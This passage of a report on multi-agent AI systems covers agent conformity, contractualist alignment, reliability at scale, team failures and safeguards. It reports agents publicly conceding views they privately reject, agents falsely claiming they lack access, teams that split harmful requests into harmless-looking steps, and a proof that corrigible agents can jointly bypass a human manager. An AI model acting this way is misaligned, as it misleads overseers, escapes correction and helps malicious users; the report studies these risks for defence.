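The agents' opinions were so alike that the model's own view of a topic may be replacing the user's. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity in meaning of 0.745, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic, though this is based on only 33 opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

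Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents ever did. A correction also affects only future discussions, so the more active an agent has been, the more old mistakes its user would have to find and fix by hand.

Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, with GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. The platform's own method represented the agents' opinions best, but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on the statement. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. It represented the opinions less well, though the judges disagreed widely about how much. No users judged the statements, so it's unclear whether they would have recognised their own views in either version.

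### Justifying a rule to each person

Contractualism, a family of theories in moral philosophy, sets a stricter test than approval by the group. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, a rule is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Suppose a hospital rule letting all staff see every patient record saves each of 1,000 employees a minute a day, but exposes one patient's diagnosis to a neighbour who works in the kitchen. The minutes add up to nearly 17 hours a day, so the rule might pass a test based on totals. A contractualist instead compares the complaints one person at a time. The patient's complaint is far more serious than any one employee's complaint about losing a minute, so the patient can reasonably reject the rule.

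*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies this approach to AI systems, which would follow principles that people with different values could agree on under fair conditions. It acknowledges that they may fail to agree. Failure matters less when a system hardly affects outsiders, because the parties then only miss out on the benefits of cooperating.

Edelman and colleagues want negotiating agents to consider both whether a deal is profitable and whether it is justifiable to each party and to the institutions that would enforce it. They also suggest that agents make commitments based on values. For example, if a supplier's agent commits to protecting patients' privacy, the hospital it is negotiating with learns something about how the agent will act in situations the contract doesn't mention. Both ideas are still proposals, and how to formalise such commitments remains an open question.

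Asking everyone affected by every decision would take too long. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that agents approximate the agreement people would reach, and put in more effort when more is at stake. An agent might follow an existing rule, or ask what would happen if everyone did the same, which would rule out booking a table at every restaurant in town. It might simulate a negotiation between the people affected, or bring in the people themselves. It picks the method *m* with the highest expected value of

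Π Δ*uᵢ*(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)

where *x*ₘ is the outcome the method leads to, Δ*uᵢ* is each party's gain from it and *C* is the cost of using the method. The symbol Π means that the gains are multiplied together, as in Nash's bargaining rule.

Suppose following a rule takes no effort and gives two parties gains of 2 each, for a product of 4. Simulating a negotiation takes effort, which counts as a deduction of 3. If the simulation would raise the expected product to 12, it is worth 9 after the deduction, so the agent should run it. If it would raise the product only to 5, it is worth 2, which is less than 4, so the agent should follow the rule.

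Subtracting a cost brings back a problem that the product rule had avoided, because a party could get more attention for its case just by using bigger numbers. If one party reports its gains on a scale ten times larger, the products in the routine case become 40 and 50. The simulation is then worth 47, so the agent runs it after all.

Levine and colleagues tested a simpler version by giving four models different instructions on 240 cases, half of them hard. In one case, an agent needs a protected file belonging to a research partner it can't contact. Simulating a negotiation gave nearly perfect answers but used the most computing. Following rules used little computing but was often wrong in the hard cases, where everyone would benefit from breaking the rule. Models that first chose between the two methods fell between them on both computing and accuracy.

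The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so the test shows that models can apply this reasoning, but not that the people affected would accept the results. Similarly, an agent that imagines its research partner consenting still doesn't have the partner's consent. It should ask if it can wait for an answer, or if opening the file would exceed its mandate.

### Do agents persuade each other or conform?

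In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of the small model Qwen3-14B opposing priorities, such as low cost and high quality. The copies discussed dilemmas for up to seven rounds, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan. They agreed about 91% of the time at the start of training and 97% by the end, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 judged the trained model better at resolving conflicts than the original.

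These agents had good reason to agree, since their instructions told them to take the other side's aims into account and training gave no reward for failed negotiations. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent had to protect confidentiality and the other to seek justice. The trained model's solution was for the therapist to encourage the client to come forward. This serves both values unless the client refuses, in which case the original conflict returns.

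Models also differ in how easily they give way. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. The models had no assigned values, but GPT-4.1 tended to appeal to personal autonomy and honesty, while the other two put more weight on empathy and dialogue.

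When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered at the same time, they agreed immediately in 66% of cases. In later rounds, Claude changed its verdict in 28% of the disputes and GPT-4.1 in only 3%. When they took turns, nearly 90% of the debates ended in agreement in the first round if Claude went first, but only about 40% did if GPT-4.1 went first. GPT-4.1 rarely changed a verdict it had already given, but it readily adopted Claude's when Claude answered first. The quality of the arguments alone can't explain why the order mattered so much.

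In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the models also came to cite more of the same values. They may have persuaded each other, or a model that gave in may have borrowed the other's reasons to explain its new verdict. All three models are now old, so these effects may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

Newer models can also publicly agree with a position they privately reject. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) asked agents for their views off the record. In a discussion about when to submit a research paper, an agent running on Qwen 3.5 397B said it had "conceded publicly to protect my tenure prospects" but still wanted to publish quickly.

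Agents sometimes reach agreement without either persuading the other. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that, with some families of models, discussion ends outside the range of the starting opinions. If two agents want to spend 40% and 60% of a budget on privacy and settle on 75%, a preference built into the model may have moved them both, since neither compromise nor persuasion by the other agent would explain a figure above 60%.

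New information can justify an agent's change of mind. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) recommends comparing the change with what the agent does on its own. Testers could have an agent reconsider alone, then show it only the other agent's verdict, then a strong argument, then a weak one. An agent that changes its position as much in response to a weak argument as to a strong one is conforming.

### Three kinds of agreement

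Parties can sign the same text with very different degrees of commitment:

| | Hospital example | What could end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full agreement | All groups restrict access because they accept that privacy matters most here | A good argument against the shared reason |
| Same action, different reasons | All groups want an access log: patients for privacy, doctors to trace errors, managers to avoid lawsuits | A change that removes one group's reason |
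| Temporary compromise | Patients tolerate wider access because they can't afford to go to court | A change in power, such as a charity paying for the case |

The political philosopher John Rawls made a similar distinction between principles that people with different world views each support for their own moral reasons and a truce that lasts only while the balance of power holds. The speed contest between Anthropic's agents was closer to a truce, since each agent's instructions still called for a different programming language.

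Full agreement is the hardest kind for agents to reach. *In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks* explains that, for Habermas, deliberation makes an answer right, provided that everyone is honest and willing to change their beliefs. An agent with a mandate can't meet that condition on its own. If the doctors' agent convinces the patients' agent that speed matters more than privacy, the patients still believe the opposite, and their agent no longer represents them. The patients' agent should take the argument back to the patients and let them decide.

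Agents can look for actions that several values support, without asking anyone to change their values. They should record each party's reason for supporting the action, so that the others can tell when it no longer applies. A temporary compromise also needs an end date, or at least a review date.

### False principles, vague words and lost dissent

A party can avoid trading away a demand by calling it a matter of principle. Suppose the managers' agent says that respect for patients rules out storing records abroad, which happens to exclude the main rival of the managers' favourite supplier. Edelman and colleagues list protection against such false claims as an open question. The other agents can test whether the managers keep to the principle when it is inconvenient by asking them to apply the same rule to their favourite supplier's backups. A commitment to follow the rule in future purchases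 would be better evidence, because breaking it would damage the managers' record. Even with both tests, the other agents cannot distinguish a sincere principle from a false one that the managers can follow without giving anything up.

Vague wording creates the opposite problem, where everyone can sign the agreement because it settles nothing. All three groups might accept that "staff should have appropriate access". To check whether they agree on what that means, a mediator could privately ask each group's agent whether the text allows access in ten cases, such as a nurse from another ward or a researcher studying diabetes. If the doctors' agent would allow access in eight cases and the patients' agent in three, they disagree about at least five. The groups may still want to sign and get on with the work, but the text should list the cases they haven't settled.

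Mediators also need to record disagreement early. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, every wrong decision had become unanimous by the third round of debate. A verification vote could correct mistakes if it was held before the debate, but it had no effect afterwards because the agents no longer disagreed. Each agent should therefore submit its position and reasons before it reads anyone else's, and nobody should be able to overwrite that record.

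The final text can then include a minority statement, like a dissenting opinion in a court judgment. In it, the minority would state which clause they object to, why, and what evidence should reopen the question. If the patients' agent objected that kitchen staff might look up their neighbours, and the access log later shows that staff did this, the hospital knows which clause to reconsider.

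## Keeping collaboration reliable in large and changing systems

Once the hospital's groups have agreed on who may see a patient's record, agents have to apply that rule thousands of times, while new agents join and developers replace the models used by existing ones. A procedure that works for four agents in a trial can fail for eighty, even if each agent performs as well as it did in the trial.

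### How reliability changes with size

Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, and agents get each step right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole job succeeds with probability

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

With 50 steps, the figure falls to 36%.

Extra agents can make up for this if they do the same work in parallel. Say three agents each answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

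0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If the three agents make all the same errors, their majority vote is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single agent. If they act as one agent on half of the questions and independently on the other half, the majority is right 93.6% of the time.

Having three agents vote on each step of the ten-step job would triple its cost. The vote would raise the success rate from 82% to 99% if the agents' errors were independent, but the rate would stay at 82% if their errors were identical.

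Larger groups also have more pairs of agents that can misunderstand each other or do incompatible work. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 agents and 3,160 for 80. Groups of language models already struggle to agree on a single number as they grow.

### Eighty agents building one game

For its August 2026 study, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a code repository. To add work to the game, an agent submitted a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main version.

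Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their pull requests as the swarms grew. At 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial sharing.

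Agents can reasonably keep to separate files, since human teams divide up work too. This becomes a problem when one change affects many files, such as a new combat rule that alters the map, the characters and the interface.

Anthropic told some swarms which teams to form and gave others a chief executive that assigned the work, but neither formal structure made much difference. The games were all bad, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves, so a high merge rate shows that agents could combine their work but doesn't measure its quality.

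### When every agent has the same idea

In an early version of the game experiment, the agents ran on the same model and started at the same time. Eighteen out of 30 named their branch, a separate line of work on the code, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

A duplicate name is easy to fix, but the same tendency can overwhelm a shared resource. Anthropic also had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000. Each agent had a sensible reason to ask often, but they all did so at once. Similar thinking may also help pricing agents match one another without a private channel.

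Similarity can be useful when agents need to do the same thing, such as follow one file format, because they may settle on it without discussion, but it does harm when they need to do different things or take turns. Anthropic expects agents' behaviour to vary more in ordinary use than it did in these tests, because the agents will have different instructions and histories and many will come from different companies.

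### When several agents beat one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four team designs. In one design the agents worked independently and a program joined their results together. In the others they reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did some of both. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and teams had the same computing budget as single agents. These are the results on five of the six benchmarks:

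| Task | Success of one agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the best team completed 63.1% of the financial tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can follow the news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations. In Minecraft, a single agent can make an object in three quick actions: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. Teams split these actions between agents and used up their budget on messages.

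Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but this is a loose guide. Debating teams gained slightly on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, while coordinated teams lost 19% on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The statistical model behind the threshold explains about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to, though it picked the best design 87% of the time.

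The study also reports that independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times and coordinated teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks. Failed tasks rose by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for single agents.

There is a theoretical reason to expect little from teams that merely divide up one agent's thinking. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that team members produce from *C*. Then

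*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this on questions that require linking several facts, with models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. Each side could use the same number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) for reasoning. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39% and the best team design 38%. Teams won only at 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning.

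The inequality compares a team with a single agent that makes full use of what it reads. But models overlook things in long or cluttered material, so a team that splits up the reading may do better. The argument also doesn't apply to agents with different principals, because no single agent could see all their private information.

Teams can also explore more widely. Anthropic had 45 agents running on Mythos Preview look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents used a forum to coordinate and review one another's findings, and they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the code assigned to the separate agents, and within that code Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches,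 so running both would find more than either alone.

### How teams fail

The best-known classification of team failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks and has 14 failure modes. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups of failure modes. System design issues include violating the task's specification and having no rule for when to stop. Inter-agent misalignment includes ignoring another agent's input and drifting off the task. Task verification failures are missing or incorrect checks on the results.

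Verification seems especially important. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to agents that diagnose faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a run that ends in a wrong answer has usually passed a bad check, but that check was still the last chance to catch the error.

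Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because a badly structured organisation can fail even if its members are highly capable (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Anthropic's game swarms partly support this, since most of the newer models merged their work only by avoiding collaboration.

The teams in that taxonomy mostly worked for one principal. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents had separate principals and private documents. The models included Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The study identifies 20 failure modes, many of them surprisingly basic:

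- Agents often didn't contact the others at all, even with a directory of who was available. Whether they did depended mostly on whether the task named the documents that others held.
- Lead agents submitted their work before colleagues had replied, more often in larger teams.
- An agent in an antitrust case reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, which was with a colleague it had never contacted.
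- An agent that could fetch web pages with a script said it had no access because its browser tool was off. When others accept such a claim, nobody tries again.

No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some repeated a calculation, but they accepted statements about files, records and access without checking them. Unless software checks such claims, a group like this is no more reliable than its least reliable member.

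### Safe members, unsafe group

A group can also be less safe than its members. Hagag and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o completed harmful tasks for a malicious user when it worked alone and in teams of four specialists:

| Harmful tasks completed | Web browser | Writing code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% |
| Specialists under a coordinator | 31% | 17.5% |
| Specialists in a chain | 16% | 42.5% |
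| Specialists as equals | 7% | 20.6% |

The coordinator broke a browser task into clicks and form entries that looked harmless to the specialists carrying them out. In the chain, a harmful request looked like an ordinary design specification by the time it reached later agents. No arrangement was safest for both kinds of work, and performance on legitimate tasks did not reveal the risk. With two browser specialists, harmful completions rose to 38% while success on legitimate tasks rose from 93% to 95%.

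The choice of model mattered more than how the agents were arranged. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks, however the agents were arranged. Strong safety training can therefore remain effective when work is split across a team of agents, at least on these tests.

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that individually corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group.

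In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for a human manager to decide, or cancel it. The manager knows what the campaigns are worth but sometimes makes the wrong choice. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the other campaign is cancelled, an agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits.

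If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint value is 0.4 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. The agents then expect these results, with agent 1's first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

In both columns, agent 1 does better by launching, because if it waits, the manager might run only the other campaign. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too. Both therefore bypass the manager, though each would expect a better result if both waited.

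A general condition explains the switch. An agent that expects to gain *μ* by acting, with standard deviation *σ*, prefers to wait if

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*)

where *β* measures how error-prone the manager is, here 1. For an agent on its own, 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5. But if agent 2 launches, agent 1's launch adds only 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. That has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit drops to 0.16 and agent 1 no longer waits.

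If the campaigns' values added up, a group of corrigible agents would be corrigible at any size, so separate budgets might solve the problem. A manager who never made mistakes would also solve it, since the limit grows without bound as *β* approaches zero. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that the agents can't communicate but can bypass the manager. Software should block unapproved launches where it can.

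Anderson also argues that safety often doesn't carry over from agents to groups, pointing to several recent incidents in which agents coordinated without permission.

### Safeguards and what they cost

**Varied models** reduce shared errors, but the added models have to be accurate enough. The three agents that were each right 90% of the time and shared half their errors had a majority accuracy of 93.6%. Replacing two of them with independent models that are right 85% of the time raises it to 95.2%. If the replacements are right only 75% of the time, it falls to 90%, no better than the best agent alone.

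**Rate limits** would have protected the job queue. If 100 agents each send 30 requests a second to a system that can handle 10 a second in total, they send 300 times what it can handle. Limiting each agent to one request every ten seconds brings the total down to 10 a second, but also delays urgent jobs. Like a suspension, the limit should apply to each principal, not each agent. Agents should also wait different lengths of time before retrying, because identical agents that all retry after 60 seconds will overload the system again. A random number generator should set each delay, since copies of one model may all pick the same number when asked to choose at random.

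**Shared conventions** let agents settle names, formats and turn-taking in advance. Anthropic suggests a central forum for agreeing on them, but cautions that the forum's success depends on the agents' instructions and willingness to collaborate. A bad convention also spreads to every agent, and a forum gives agents a place to collude.

**Checkpoints** are saved versions of the work that have passed a check, so that a failure doesn't mean starting again. Suppose each step succeeds 98% of the time, a check costs half as much as a step, and checks always find errors. The table compares the average cost, in steps, of checking only at the end and checking after every step:

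| Length of job | Check at the end | Check every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | 13 | 15 |
| 50 steps | 139 | 77 |

Frequent checks waste effort on the short job but nearly halve the total effort on the long one. Checks that miss errors save less, and an agent that shares the worker's blind spots is likely to miss some.

**Rollback** returns the system to an earlier checkpoint. It can restore a file but can't unsend an email or recover money sent to a stranger, so agents should leave irreversible actions until after the check. In a large team, rollback also discards good work. If one agent corrupts a shared file at noon and the team notices at three, everything other agents have built on that file since noon is suspect.

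**Isolating a failing agent** means cutting off its messages and credentials while the other agents keep working. This stops an error from spreading, but false alarms become more frequent as the group grows. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of healthy agents a day, it isolates one agent every ten days in a group of 10, and ten agents a day in a group of 1,000. Another agent or a person must also be able to take over the isolated agent's work. Isolation doesn't help much if all the agents run on the same model and fail for the same reason.

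Logs should record what happened in files and databases as well as what agents said about it. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that, without such records, an outsider can't tell whether an agent that falsely reports "not provided" is lying or mistaken. Logs take up storage and may expose private data. Reviewers who read each agent's log separately may also miss a harmful task split between agents, because each part may look harmless on its own.

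Agents do best to escalate to a person when they have conflicting orders or can't undo a mistake, but human attention doesn't grow with the number of agents. If each of 80 agents asks one supervisor a question every hour, the supervisor has 45 seconds for each and soon starts approving requests without thinking. The team should combine related questions into one report that describes the conflict, what the agents have already done and which actions are on hold.

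### Testing the whole group

A test of a group of agents has to measure more than whether the group finished the job. Shekkizhar and colleagues separately check the system's records, whether the final product is correct, and how each agent behaved towards its own principal. A single overall score would count a correct contract as a success even if the buyer's agent revealed a confidential price limit to get it.

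If one agent could do the job, testers should also compare the group with a single agent that has the same budget. They should run the group at several sizes, because some problems may appear with 80 members but not with 10. They should make one member fail or lie, then measure how far the damage spreads and how long recovery takes. They should also measure how often members make the same mistake at the same time.

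Testers cannot cover every combination of models. A team with five roles and three possible models for each has 243 versions. Even 300 runs of one version without a serious failure show only, with 95% confidence, that its rate of serious failure is below about 1%. Results also go out of date when the team changes. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that adding agents often disrupted ways of passing on tasks that had previously worked. The organisation running a team should therefore repeat the most important tests after each change, and try a new model in one role before using it in all of them.

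Judging by what they publish, developers do little multi-agent testing. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards, apart from some basic tests of group capabilities in the Opus 5 card. The Arena can reveal lying and price-fixing among a few competing agents, but it can't show whether 80 agents can share a codebase or whether a team of agents will accept correction.

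Adding one more benchmark wouldn't be enough. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four existing safety benchmarks, none chosen to test multi-agent risks. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). If tests of individual agents rank models' safety this differently, a group's good result on one test is weak evidence of how it will behave in a different job.
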